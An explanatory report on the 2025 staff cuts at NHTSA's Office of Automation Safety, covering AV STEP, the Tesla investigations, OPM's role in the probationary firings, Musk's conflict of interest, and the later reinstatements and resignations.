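# The 2025 staff cuts at the US auto safety agency's automation safety office

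## How NHTSA oversaw automated driving before February 2025

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the part of the US Department of Transportation that sets safety standards for motor vehicles and oversees recalls. On 14 February 2025 it dismissed about 4% of its staff, during a government-wide firing of recent hires that reporters linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk publicly led. Musk is also chief executive of Tesla, whose driving software NHTSA was investigating at the time. According to press reports, three of those dismissed worked in the agency's Office of Automation Safety, a unit of about seven people that writes rules for self-driving vehicles.

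How much those dismissals could have weakened oversight, particularly of Tesla, depends on what that office did and what other parts of NHTSA did without it.

### Self-certification and recalls

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. No federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. According to NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a manufacturer that has certified a vehicle may sell it or run it on public roads without further action from the agency. The manufacturer may also add technology that no standard covers, provided the technology creates no unreasonable safety risk and the vehicle still complies with the standards.

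An automated driving system does the whole driving task in some or all conditions without a human supervising (Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International). Driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human supervises (Level 2). Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2, despite the second one's name. In January 2025 no federal standard set a performance level for automated driving systems, so a company could generally install one in a car that met existing federal safety standards without seeking federal approval. NHTSA expected that it might one day need such a standard, but acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics to support one did not yet exist.

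Federal oversight mostly happens after a problem appears. NHTSA hears of a possible problem from owners, manufacturers, dealers or police, gathers information, and may open an investigation. Investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer has to recall and fix it, and software can be fixed with an update. NHTSA called crash reporting and follow-up investigations "principally reactive" because they begin only after a crash.

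Companies need advance permission only for vehicles that do not meet the standards, many of which assume a human driver who needs mirrors and a windshield. A manufacturer can request an exemption for up to 2,500 such vehicles a year. By January 2025, NHTSA had received fewer than five such requests for automated vehicles and had granted one, to Nuro. A separate process for imported test vehicles was used more, allowing 293 automated vehicles to run in 249 projects between 2016 and the end of 2023, often on fixed routes that agency staff had reviewed turn by turn. Reviewing exemptions is slow, specialised work for small numbers of vehicles, and NHTSA assigned it to its new automation office along with other jobs.

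### The rule-writers and the investigators

News reports about the 2025 cuts often conflate two NHTSA offices, one of which is the Office of Automation Safety. Ann Carlson (2023), then NHTSA's acting head, said in *Automated Road Transportation Symposium (ARTS23) Keynote Address* that the agency had set up this office earlier that year inside its existing Office of Rulemaking. She listed four duties for it: developing the next generation of safety standards, processing petitions, managing exemptions and overseeing safety demonstrations.

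The other is the Office of Defects Investigation, which is part of the agency's enforcement side and ran the Tesla investigations. An organisation slide in *Overview of Select NHTSA Activities* (Chasins, 2024) lists the two offices separately. Katherine Chasins, a division chief in the Office of Automation Safety, showed that office with three divisions, for automation standards, automation exemptions and special programs. Under enforcement, she listed a separate new unit, the Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division, within the Office of Defects Investigation.

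Losing staff in the Office of Automation Safety does not in itself remove any investigators from Tesla cases. It could still hurt those cases if the investigators relied on the office's rule-writers for advice, but the evidence that they did is thin. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*, one of the dismissed engineers told the Washington Post that the cuts would damage the government's ability to understand "the safety case behind Tesla's vehicles", which very few federal employees had ever been able to do. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.) These remarks from an anonymous former employee describe scarce expertise, but they don't show that the office worked on a particular investigation.

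In the interview published as Transport Topics' *NHTSA Capable of Regulating High-Tech Vehicles, Carlson Says*, Carlson mentioned the new office and then the agency's interdisciplinary teams, which combined software, engineering and legal skills for oversight. The use of such teams in a small agency also suggests that its automation specialists could talk to its investigators at least sometimes. But this is an inference, and Carlson did not describe any such arrangement for Tesla.

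The evidence for the office's size also comes from press reporting. The Washington Post reported that it had roughly seven people, and both Engadget and Shakil, writing for Reuters, repeated the figure. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell later criticized the DOGE cuts and said the office had just four people at one point. That is consistent with an office of seven losing three people.

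### The AV STEP proposal

The office's main product was a proposal for a national program called AV STEP, the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (ADS stands for "automated driving system"). Carlson had hoped to publish the proposal in the fall of 2023. It appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, with Chasins as the contact for non-legal questions.

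AV STEP was meant to let NHTSA examine automated vehicles before something went wrong. The program would have been voluntary and open to vehicle manufacturers, developers of automated driving systems, fleet operators, and the integrators who fit a system to a vehicle. One or more of these companies would have had to keep operational control of the vehicles, which would have excluded those that private owners drive.

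NHTSA planned two levels of participation. Step 1 was for vehicles that rely on trained staff, on board or remote, to watch the system continuously and intervene when needed, and Step 2 was for vehicles that do not. A company could enter at either level, but vehicles that relied on trained staff could not carry members of the public. NHTSA reasoned that a system that still needs trained staff has known limitations or requires further validation.

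An applicant would have had to submit its safety case and an independent expert's assessment of it. NHTSA would have rejected an assessor who was controlled by a party with a financial interest in the application, who held a financial interest in such a party, or whose fee depended on the result. The applicant would also have had to disclose any other assessments it had started, so that it could not drop an unfavourable one and seek a better one without telling NHTSA. Agency staff would then have reviewed the file, asked follow-up questions and written terms for each operation, including where the vehicles could run and how many could operate.

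Once admitted, a company would have reported every quarter on:

- the number and identity of its vehicles, and the zip codes they ran in
- miles driven with the system engaged, by zip code and hour of day, and with or without fallback staff on board
- vehicles that got stuck and needed recovery
- minor contacts with people, animals or objects that fell below the threshold for a crash report
- hard braking, hard acceleration and unplanned interruptions to the system

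Crashes, citable traffic offences and significant changes to an operation would have required separate reports. NHTSA intended to publish much of this information because the public lacked basic facts, such as how many automated vehicles were on the road and where.

In return, companies with non-compliant vehicles could have received an exemption through a process designed for automated driving, and could have done some commercial work under it. Companies whose vehicles already complied would have gained no new legal right, but NHTSA hoped they would join to win public trust or to reassure state regulators, insurers and business partners. That seems a modest inducement for handing over so much data, and the agency was careful not to add to that inducement by treating admission as an assurance of safety.

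AV STEP would not have covered the Tesla products then under investigation. NHTSA excluded Level 2 systems, and the rule on operational control would have excluded customers' cars anyway. Tesla could have applied with a driverless taxi fleet that it ran itself, and in 2024 it had unveiled a prototype taxi, the Cybercab. The office's work was therefore more relevant to Tesla's plans than to the cars it had already sold.

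The proposal was also unfinished when the dismissals came, with public comments due a month later, by 17 March 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation withdrew it in 2026. In a January 2025 report to Congress, NHTSA (2025) listed AV STEP as one of five rulemakings in progress on automated driving. Two of the others would have adapted existing standards to vehicles without conventional controls, another concerned a general framework for judging the safety of automated driving systems, and the fifth dealt with crash reporting.

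### The Standing General Order

In June 2021, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, more than 100 manufacturers, suppliers and operators had to report.

According to Chasins's January 2024 account, companies had to report any crash in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. They had to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the same window only if the crash involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Carlson said that the reports helped investigators spot possible defect trends, and that follow-up investigations had led to several recalls.

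Tesla disliked the order. By January 2025 the company had filed more than 1,600 reports, over 80% of all those involving driver assistance, according to *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes*, an NPR story published by MPR News. Rohan Patel, a former Tesla vice president, told NPR that the data lacked context and confused the public, and that the rate of incidents was quite low. His criticism is fair when the reports are used to compare companies. Tesla has many more cars using driver assistance than its rivals and collects far more crash data from them, and a count of crashes without the miles driven cannot show whose system is safer. The criticism is weaker when applied to investigators, who used the reports as leads and could do so without mileage figures.

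The order was also temporary. The version in force in February 2025 dated from April 2023 and was set to run for three years. NHTSA was drafting a rule that would have made most of the order's requirements permanent. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping them. NHTSA kept the order and amended it in April 2025.

### The Tesla investigations open in February 2025

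The Financial Times counted eight active NHTSA investigations into Tesla in April 2025, according to The Jackpot's *Musk’s Doge Fired Self-drive Car Safety Experts at Agency That Regulates Tesla*. The investigations open that February included two into driver assistance that are very relevant to the later dispute.

In April 2024, NHTSA announced an investigation into whether an update to Tesla's Autopilot had worked. Tesla had agreed to add new safeguards to keep drivers attentive as part of a recall of more than 2 million cars in late 2023. Investigators had just finished a three-year study of Autopilot, in which they identified at least 13 fatal crashes where foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role.

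The other investigation covered 2.4 million cars and concerned crashes in low visibility while Full Self-Driving was in use. It opened in October 2024. Some press accounts say October 2023, but MPR News places the announcement after the Autopilot findings of April 2024.

A fatal crash near Seattle in April 2024 shows why responsibility is hard to assign in such cases. A Tesla ran over a motorcyclist about two minutes after the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver told police that his phone had distracted him. Police data show that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for more than a minute, that it tried to get his attention, and that he then pressed the accelerator and overrode the automatic braking. The crash can be read as a driver ignoring a system that worked properly, or as the predictable result of selling a Level 2 product under the name "Full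 Self-Driving". Tesla's critics take the second view. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls.

### Headcount, probation and DOGE

NHTSA grew quickly in the years before the cuts. Its staff rose 19%, from 675 in 2023 to 805 in fiscal 2024, according to a budget document submitted to Congress and cited in *U.S. auto safety agency that’s probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff* (Laing, 2025). An agency spokesman said the staff grew 30% over the whole Biden administration, which implies that it started at slightly more than 600.

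Fast growth left the agency with many new employees. Federal workers recently hired into a post, usually within the past one or two years, are called probationary employees and have weaker protection against dismissal than longer-serving colleagues. The Office of Automation Safety came out of the expansion, and several of its members were new to the federal government, Engadget reported.

That status mattered because of DOGE. After the 2024 election, in which Musk had spent more than $250 million to help Trump win, Trump named him and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy to lead the effort. Observers expected it to recommend drastic cuts to the federal workforce and to regulation. In mid-January 2025, outsiders could not say how much influence, if any, Musk would have over the agencies that regulate his companies.

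## The February 2025 firings and Musk's conflict of interest

NHTSA sent termination emails to some of its newest staff on the evening of Friday 14 February 2025. One went to Ian O'Dowd, a research psychologist who studied drunk and drugged driving and had worked there for less than a year. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had lost his job with no notice or severance.

The news came out in pieces over the next ten days. On 19 February, Marquette (2025) reported in Politico's *Layoffs hit regulator for auto and pipeline safety* that NHTSA and other parts of the Transportation Department had laid off staff, mostly people with less than a year's tenure. One of his four anonymous sources, a former department employee, called the cuts "pretty indiscriminate". In one of the layoff emails, which Politico had seen, NHTSA's executive director, Jack Danielson, cited guidance from the Office of Personnel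 Management (OPM), the federal government's central human-resources agency. He wrote that probationary employees had to show why keeping them was in the public interest, and that the recipient's performance had not shown this.

Unlike Politico, The Washington Post mentioned the Office of Automation Safety, in an article by Ian Duncan on 20 February. Nearly every later account of the "three out of seven" is based on that article. *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (Ionescu, 2025) quotes the Post's list of other people who lost their jobs, including an engineer who worked with crash-test dummies and staff who handled safety grants to states. The Post's sources were anonymous too. One former worker predicted "less scrutiny of robotic vehicles", but Shakil noted in his summary for Reuters that the fired workers did not believe anyone had singled them out for examining driverless cars.

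NHTSA called the cuts "modest" in a statement to the Associated Press on 23 February (Condon, 2025, *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency overseeing Tesla*). When Condon asked whether the cuts would affect the Tesla investigations, the agency pointed him to a line in the statement promising to enforce the law on all manufacturers. A day later, a spokesperson said the agency had laid off 4% of its staff. Laing reported the figure for Bloomberg. Shepardson (2025), in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*, also reported it for Reuters, along with the agency's explanation that the layoffs were part of a government-wide cut to probationary employees.

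A Financial Times article in April set off a second round of coverage. It added an objection from inside Tesla and a larger claim about the automation office. By then the Transportation Department had given Congress a count of the dismissals, but had not broken it down by office. On 12 March, Democrats on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2025) complained to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy that they still had not received the list of affected offices they had requested on 19 February. The evidence that the automation office lost three staff therefore comes from press reports, although NHTSA did not dispute the loss in its statements to reporters.

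### Counting the departures

Published totals range from about 30 to 80, largely because some include people who took the deferred resignation program, which let employees resign and keep their pay for several months. Reporters usually called it a buyout.

| Source | Date (2025) | Dismissed | Took the resignation offer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, quoted by Ionescu | 20 February | roughly half of 70 to 80 | roughly half of 70 to 80 | three anonymous people |
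| NHTSA, reported by Laing | 24 February | 4% of staff | not given | agency statement |
| U.S. Department of Transportation | 17 March | 33 | 27 | letter to Congress |
| Financial Times, summarized by ZME Science | April | roughly 30 | not given | press report |

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) sent the letter in the third row to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. Its figures cover resignations through 12 March and dismissals through 13 March. The 33 dismissals were about 4% of a staff of about 800, which agrees with NHTSA's statement. Adding the 27 resignations brings the total to 60 people, or about 7.5% of the staff.

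That is still 10 to 20 fewer than the Post reported. If the Post's total was split evenly between dismissals and resignations, it included 35 to 40 dismissals, close to the official count, so most of the gap is in the resignations. The Post's sources spoke three weeks before the department's cut-off date and may have been estimating. They may also have counted people who later withdrew or who retired by another route. The department's numbers are better for the February cuts, and the 10% figure that many outlets repeated is probably somewhat too high.

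### Three out of seven

An office of seven that loses three people has lost 43% of its staff, about ten times the rate for NHTSA as a whole. Suppose NHTSA had drawn its 33 names by lottery from all 800 employees. The chance of drawing exactly three of the seven would be

C(33,3) × C(767,4) / C(800,7) ≈ 0.0019,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Allowing for four or more brings the total to 0.0020. A lottery would hit the office this hard about once in 500 tries.

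This would be very hard to attribute to chance if NHTSA had chosen whom to fire from its whole staff, but the firings applied to probationary employees, and the new office had several. A fair calculation would start from the number of probationary employees at NHTSA and in the office, but neither number appears in the department's letter or in the press reports. Those numbers could greatly change the result. If NHTSA hypothetically had 100 probationary employees, including five in the office, dismissing 33 of the 100 at random would remove three or more of the five about one time in five.

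Picking out an office after the fact is also a problem. NHTSA is large enough to contain more than a hundred groups of seven people, and random firings would take three or more from at least one such group about 20% of the time. This objection is weaker than the point about probation, though, because Tesla's critics could have named the Office of Automation Safety in advance as one that Musk had reason to care about.

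So the arithmetic can't show that anyone targeted the office, but it can't rule that out either, because an official who wanted a smaller office could have simply let the rule apply.

Some of the April coverage overstated how concentrated the cuts were in the automation office. ZME Science reported that many of the roughly 30 people dismissed came from that office. But the office lost three of its seven people, about a tenth of the total, and even all seven would have been less than a quarter. Alfaro's *Elon Musk Fired Self-Drive Car Safety Experts* drew on the same Financial Times article and gave the figure as three of seven, so "many" probably meant many for an office of that size. Alfaro also wrote that the seven worked exclusively on rules for Tesla's vehicles, which is wrong. The office covered the whole industry, including Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

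### Who chose the names

The fullest account of how the purge worked comes from a lawsuit that unions and other groups brought in California. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, Judge William Alsup ruled later in 2025 that OPM had unlawfully directed agencies across the government to fire their probationary employees. He set out the steps from internal emails:

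- On 20 January, OPM told agencies to send it a list of every probationary employee within four days. It later asked for updates as often as daily, with an explanation for anyone an agency wanted to keep.
- On 12 February it circulated a template for the termination letter and set a deadline of the next day.
- On 14 February it extended the deadline to 17 February for everyone whom agencies had not identified as "mission-critical".

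Agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month. Alsup concluded that OPM had decided whom to fire and when. One of his examples involved another transport body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told OPM in January that the board had decided to keep all 20 of its probationary employees. An OPM adviser replied that it was "fine to exempt them" only after she wrote again on 5 February, explaining that 13 of the 20 were working on the recent air collision in Washington.

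The government said that agencies made the decisions. On 4 March, after Alsup's first order against OPM, the office reissued its January memo with a new paragraph stating that agencies had the final say. The earlier emails make it hard to believe that this was true in February.

NHTSA's email closely matches Alsup's account. Danielson's sentence about performance is almost word for word the one in OPM's template, which gave every recipient the same reason. OPM had told agencies to cite performance even for people with no poor review on file. Alsup found that the stated reason was a pretense, so the letters are not evidence of how well the three automation staff did their jobs.

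This makes it less likely that somebody at DOGE went through NHTSA's staff list looking for the people who regulated Tesla. A standard letter and a government-wide rule are enough to explain why the agency lost automation engineers in the same week as a drunk-driving researcher. Even the administration's opponents tended to describe the firings as careless. House Democrats called them "indiscriminate", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to weaken one small office.

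The rule still left officials in the department some discretion. In its March letter, the U.S. Department of Transportation listed safety posts that it had exempted from the firings as a class, including air traffic controllers, railroad safety inspectors, and pipeline inspectors and investigators. The list included no NHTSA posts, so the agency's defect investigators and automation engineers had no class exemption unless they did cybersecurity work, which was exempt throughout the department. Some individuals were also exempt, such as military spouses and people who had already completed probation in an earlier federal appointment. Each agency could propose further exemptions on grounds of public safety or national security, and the department's leaders approved some.

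NHTSA could therefore have asked to keep the three, but the letter does not show whether it did. The agency said it had "retained positions critical to the mission," which suggests that someone sorted its probationary staff by whether the agency needed them. If so, NHTSA's own managers or their superiors at the department may have made the most direct decision about the automation office.

The exemptions also help explain why NHTSA lost a larger share of its staff than the Department of Transportation as a whole. The department dismissed 788 of its more than 57,000 employees, or about 1.4%, a third of NHTSA's rate. NHTSA had grown by 30% under Biden, while the department had grown by a little over 5%. With a higher proportion of recent hires and no exempt class of jobs, NHTSA was likely to lose more of its staff.

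DOGE's role in the NHTSA cuts is much less clear than the headlines implied. Condon wrote that DOGE had enacted the cuts, and Shakil that it had fired the workers, but neither identified a DOGE employee who chose whom to fire or reviewed those choices. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, said Musk's direct involvement was unclear. Quartz reported that the White House said Musk did not officially lead DOGE, despite Trump's remarks to the contrary.

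Alsup's finding does not rule out Musk's involvement, because OPM may not have been acting independently of him. That same month, OPM emailed federal workers to ask what they had accomplished in the past week, and Laing reports that it did so at Musk's behest. On 2 April, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (2025), asked Duffy whether DOGE representatives had advised the department's personnel staff on terminations, and whether the department's lawyers had first checked those representatives for conflicts of interest. She requested answers by 11 April, and those answers would have been the most direct evidence on whether Musk was involved.

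### The conflict of interest

Musk had a conflict of interest whether or not he chose who was fired, because he ran Tesla and owned a large share of it while helping to direct a campaign that was shrinking the agency investigating it. He had complained about that agency's recalls and investigations. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024), he said he would use any government role to push for a national process for approving autonomous vehicles. Shares in Uber and Lyft fell afterwards. Michael Brooks, who directs the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that favors strict regulation, told Bloomberg that nobody should put public safety on the "political chopping block", particularly when there are "clear conflicts of interest".

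Quartz noted that the Food and Drug Administration also lost several of the staff who reviewed Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. This pattern is weaker evidence of deliberate targeting than it seems. Musk's companies work in cars, rockets, brain implants and social media, so firing recent hires at every agency was bound to affect some of the people who regulated him.

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they, or a company they serve as an officer, have a financial interest. The ban also applies to special government employees, who are temporary staff appointed for no more than 130 days in a year. The administration had given Musk that status. Because he was Tesla's chief executive, the statute covered the company's interests regardless of the size of his stake.

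Proving a violation would be much harder. Federal ethics rules define a "particular matter" as one focused on specific people or companies, or on a distinct class of them. An order to dismiss probationary employees throughout the government is probably too broad to count. A decision to remove three named engineers from the office that writes rules for self-driving cars is closer to qualifying, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it had a direct and predictable effect on Tesla and that Musk took part. No published evidence shows that he did. The ethical objection is easier to sustain because it depends only on his influence over his own regulator's budget and staff.

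In a joint interview that week, Musk and Trump responded to concerns about the conflict of interest by pledging that Musk would stay out of decisions that conflicted with his businesses, Engadget reported. Musk also argued that DOGE's actions were "fully public", so anyone who saw a conflict could point it out. This was not much of a safeguard at NHTSA, where a House committee could not find out which offices had lost staff.

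Duffy told senators at his confirmation hearing in January that he would let NHTSA continue its Tesla investigation, according to Reuters' *Trump USDOT nominee says Tesla safety probe will continue* (2025). Steven Bradbury, the nominee for deputy secretary, made a similar commitment on 20 February, the day the Post's story appeared. Shepardson reported that Bradbury promised a fair and objective approach and said yes when asked whether he would ensure regulators held Tesla accountable. Both pledges were about enforcement and did not cover staffing or rule-writing. The agency's other defense, that it was still considerably larger than four years earlier, was true of NHTSA as a whole but did not show that it had kept enough people who understood automated driving.

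It is also unclear whether Tesla gained from the cuts. The cap on exempt vehicles constrained its plans for the Cybercab, and a smaller automation office could delay both exemptions and the national rules Musk had asked for. Carscoops, summarizing the Financial Times, reported that a Tesla manager thought NHTSA needed more safety oversight staff, and that a dismissed worker told the newspaper the cuts could hurt Tesla.

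The fired engineer who told the Post that the government would struggle to understand Tesla's safety case may also be right. A smaller office might both examine Tesla's technology less closely and take longer to approve its taxis. Whether the cuts help or hurt Tesla makes little legal difference, because the ethics rules count a possible loss as a financial interest, just like a possible gain.

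## Reinstatement, resignations and the size of the office from March 2025

A federal judge forced the Transportation Department to reverse nearly all of its February firings about a month later. NHTSA still lost more than a quarter of its staff that year, because far more people accepted an offer to resign than had been fired.

### The reinstatement order

On 6 March 2025, 19 states and the District of Columbia sued the department and other federal agencies in Maryland. They argued that the government had carried out a mass layoff without the required advance notice, leaving the states unprepared to support those who lost their jobs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland v. United States Department of Agriculture* covers the history of the case.

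Judge James Bredar granted a temporary restraining order on 13 March. He reasoned that the firings were a "reduction in force", the civil service term for a layoff, and not dismissals for poor performance as the government had claimed. According to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*, an agency must notify the state when it lays off at least 50 employees in one "competitive area", the part of an organization whose staff compete with one another to keep their jobs. NHTSA's 33 dismissals alone would not have met that threshold, but Bredar's order covered whole departments, and Transportation was one of 18 agencies that had to reinstate their probationary staff by 17 March.

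The department reported rescinding at least 775 terminations. It had counted 788 dismissals in its letter to Congress. If both figures cover the same people, at most 13 terminations still stood, so at least 20 of NHTSA's 33 dismissed employees had their terminations rescinded. The true number is probably close to 33.

This protection lasted less than four weeks. On 21 March the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, declined to suspend the order because Bredar was about to hear arguments on a longer-lasting preliminary injunction. He granted the injunction on 1 April, finding that the firings had probably broken the law and were still harming the states. On 9 April the appeals court suspended it by two votes to one. The majority thought the government would probably show that Bredar had no jurisdiction over the states' claims. The judges did not decide whether the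 firings were lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers*. On 8 September the Fourth Circuit held that the states lacked standing, meaning they were not entitled to bring this challenge, and directed the lower court to dismiss the case.

From 9 April, Bredar's injunction no longer stopped the department from firing the same people again, although no appeals court had approved the way it first fired them.

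Judge Alsup's parallel case in California did less for NHTSA's staff. His reinstatement order of 13 March named six departments, not including Transportation, and the Supreme Court blocked it on 8 April, also for lack of standing. His later finding against OPM supports the view that NHTSA's firings were unlawful too, but it does not by itself show that his court gave anyone at the Transportation Department their job back or any other remedy.

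### What happened to the 33

Most of the 18 agencies told Bredar that they would place reinstated workers on paid administrative leave rather than return them to work. Michigan Public reported that by the time of the April stay, the vast majority of reinstated workers across the government were at least on paid leave, and many had returned to full duty.

*DOT opens a second round of deferred resignation program* (Marquette and Pawlyk, 2025) is the best account of rehiring at the Transportation Department. It reported on 1 April that the department had hired back "many" of the people it had fired, but Marquette and Pawlyk could not say whether it would fire them again in a later layoff. No published record shows how many of NHTSA's 33, or of the three from the Office of Automation Safety, returned to work, stayed on leave, resigned or lost their jobs a second time. The three terminations were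 probably rescinded along with nearly all the others, but this is an inference from the department's totals, and it does not show whether the three worked on automated vehicles at NHTSA again.

### The second resignation offer

On 1 April the department emailed its staff a second deferred resignation offer. Anyone who accepted by 7 April would keep their pay and benefits through 30 September, resign on that date, and be protected from the department's planned layoffs. The ineligible jobs that Marquette and Pawlyk listed resembled those exempt from the February firings. The list again left out NHTSA's defect investigators and automation engineers, although the department said that other specialties might also be exempt.

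Layoff rules generally work against employees with short service, like those Bredar had just reinstated. When the offer closed on 7 April, nobody knew how long his injunction would last, and the appeals court suspended it two days later. Some reinstated workers elsewhere in the government took similar offers, so some of NHTSA's 33 may also have resigned after getting their jobs back.

In July, Shepardson reported that, according to staffing data Congress had received, NHTSA had 772 employees on 31 May and was shrinking to 555 under the departure programs. That is a loss of 217 people, or 28%, more than six times the number dismissed in February. Bredar's order could not reverse these departures, because the employees had agreed to leave.

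These departures were not entirely voluntary, since the department had warned of layoffs when it made the offer. That July, consumer groups lobbying against budget cuts said firings and "forced retirements" had "decimated" the agency.

An open resignation offer also gives managers little control over whom they lose. A manager who has to dismiss people can try to keep scarce specialists, but the staff with the best prospects elsewhere may be the quickest to accept a resignation offer. At NHTSA, those could well be software and automation engineers. The reported totals cover whole agencies, so they don't show whether this happened or how much experience was lost. In their March letter to Duffy, Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote that the entire senior career leadership of one of his safety agencies, which they did not name, had announced retirements in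 February. Those leaders had more than 150 years of experience between them.

Staff losses elsewhere in the department are evidence against the idea that anyone singled out NHTSA because of Tesla. The Federal Highway Administration and the Federal Transit Administration, neither of which regulates carmakers, also lost more than a quarter of their staff. The department as a whole lost only about 7%, largely because the Federal Aviation Administration, which has most of the employees and many of the exempt jobs, lost less than 5%. Outside aviation, the department lost roughly 18%.

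Duffy said in July that the department had not cut any safety-critical employees. NHTSA's whole mission is road and vehicle safety, so his statement is true of the agency only if resignations do not count as cuts or if many of its jobs do not count as safety-critical.

### Was NHTSA still larger than before?

According to CBT News, the agency defended the February firings by pointing out that it was still 30% larger than four years earlier, when it had roughly 600 employees. That defense no longer held by the end of the year, because resignations had reduced the staff to 555, about 8% below the earlier level.

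The comparison is a little uncertain because official sources count staff in different ways. For fiscal 2024, NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows 789 permanent positions but 762 full-time equivalents, a measure in which two half-time employees count as one. The budget document that Laing cited in February gave 805. These differences of up to about 5% are far too small to explain a 28% fall, but they could account for much of the shortfall against 2021.

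The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) says the agency reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026, almost exactly the number in the July data and down from a peak of 790 in 2024. USAFacts, which compiles government statistics, counted 545 in May 2026, 7.9% fewer than in 2012.

The table below includes these counts and the full-time equivalents from the two most recent budget requests. The later request is NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*.

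| Period | Staff | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 762 | full-time equivalents | NHTSA |
| 31 May 2025 | 772 | employees | Shepardson |
| Fiscal 2025 | 782 | full-time equivalents | NHTSA |
| January 2026 | 554 | active employees | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2026 | 545 | employees | USAFacts |
| Fiscal 2026 | 590 | full-time equivalents, budgeted | NHTSA |
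| Fiscal 2027 | 544 | full-time equivalents, requested | NHTSA |

The fiscal 2025 figure is misleading. NHTSA appears to have grown during the year of the cuts, probably because people who took the resignation offer stayed on the payroll until 30 September, the last day of the federal fiscal year. Many of them would have stopped working months earlier.

The budget documents also suggest that the agency shrank to 555 because of how many people accepted the offer, not because anyone chose that size. NHTSA's fiscal 2026 budget request, published in May 2025, sought funding for 697 full-time equivalents. The planned reduction came partly from transferring support jobs, such as human resources and IT, to the Secretary's office. By January the agency was about 140 people below that plan.

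The request for fiscal 2027 would keep it there. The drop from 590 to 544 comes from moving about 59 more support posts to central services. Without that transfer, the total would rise slightly, to 603. NHTSA also listed 603 permanent positions for fiscal 2026. It had 545 employees in May, fewer than in January, which left dozens of those positions unfilled.

Congress gave NHTSA $23 million less for fiscal 2026 than the $1.6 billion the administration had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service. Program funds also fell by about 18% for both rulemaking, from $21.2 million to $17.3 million, and enforcement, from $19.3 million to $15.7 million. They pay for things like testing and outside research, and the agency budgets for salaries separately.

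### The automation office after the firings

NHTSA divides its staffing tables by funding account, so they do not show how many people work in the Office of Automation Safety. The available information about the office's later size comes from politicians and one short agency statement.

After Representative Frank Pallone cited reports that NHTSA had lost as much as 35% of its expert staff, the agency replied in June 2025 that "significantly fewer people have left" and that it was boosting its automation office, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management. Pallone's figure was too high, but not by much, given the 28% that emerged the following month. NHTSA's count may have left out people who had agreed to resign but were still drawing pay. The claim about the automation office is even harder to assess because the agency gave no number. It could describe hiring one engineer into an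 office of four, or taking back staff whom a court had ordered the agency to reinstate.

The office had plenty to do. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, NHTSA gave it a leading part in the automated vehicle framework that Duffy announced in April 2025. The framework included rewriting safety standards for vehicles without driver controls.

At a confirmation hearing on 16 July, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, who had pushed for the office's funding, asked Jonathan Morrison, Trump's nominee to run NHTSA, to commit to staffing it fully. Peters cited reports that the office had lost more than half of its people. Morrison, who had been the agency's chief counsel during Trump's first term and had since worked at Apple, said he knew only what he had read in the media and thought many people had left through the deferred resignation program. He noted that Duffy had promised to fill gaps where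 the department's priorities required it. When Peters pressed him, Morrison said he would look to hire enough people to meet those goals, but he did not commit to a number or a date.

Morrison's written answers were more guarded. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asked him to answer yes or no whether he opposed further layoffs at an agency that had already lost 27.8% of its employees. He replied that he was not yet at NHTSA and did not know how it allocated its staff. He gave the same reply when she asked whether the departures would undermine investigations, when Senator Ed Markey asked what he would do to get the staff NHTSA needed, and when Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked him to commit to maintaining the workforce. He told Markey and Blunt Rochester that he would seek "sufficient staffing" for the agency's mission.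 An outsider could reasonably not know the staffing of each division, but he could have answered Cantwell's question about layoffs without knowing it. Peters did not return to staffing in his written questions.

Cantwell gave the only later headcount for the automation office. She said at a 2026 hearing that it had four people at some point in the previous year, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*. But Peters had said the office lost more than half its staff, which would have left at most three of its seven people. The two senators may have been describing different months, or Peters may have been repeating an inflated report.

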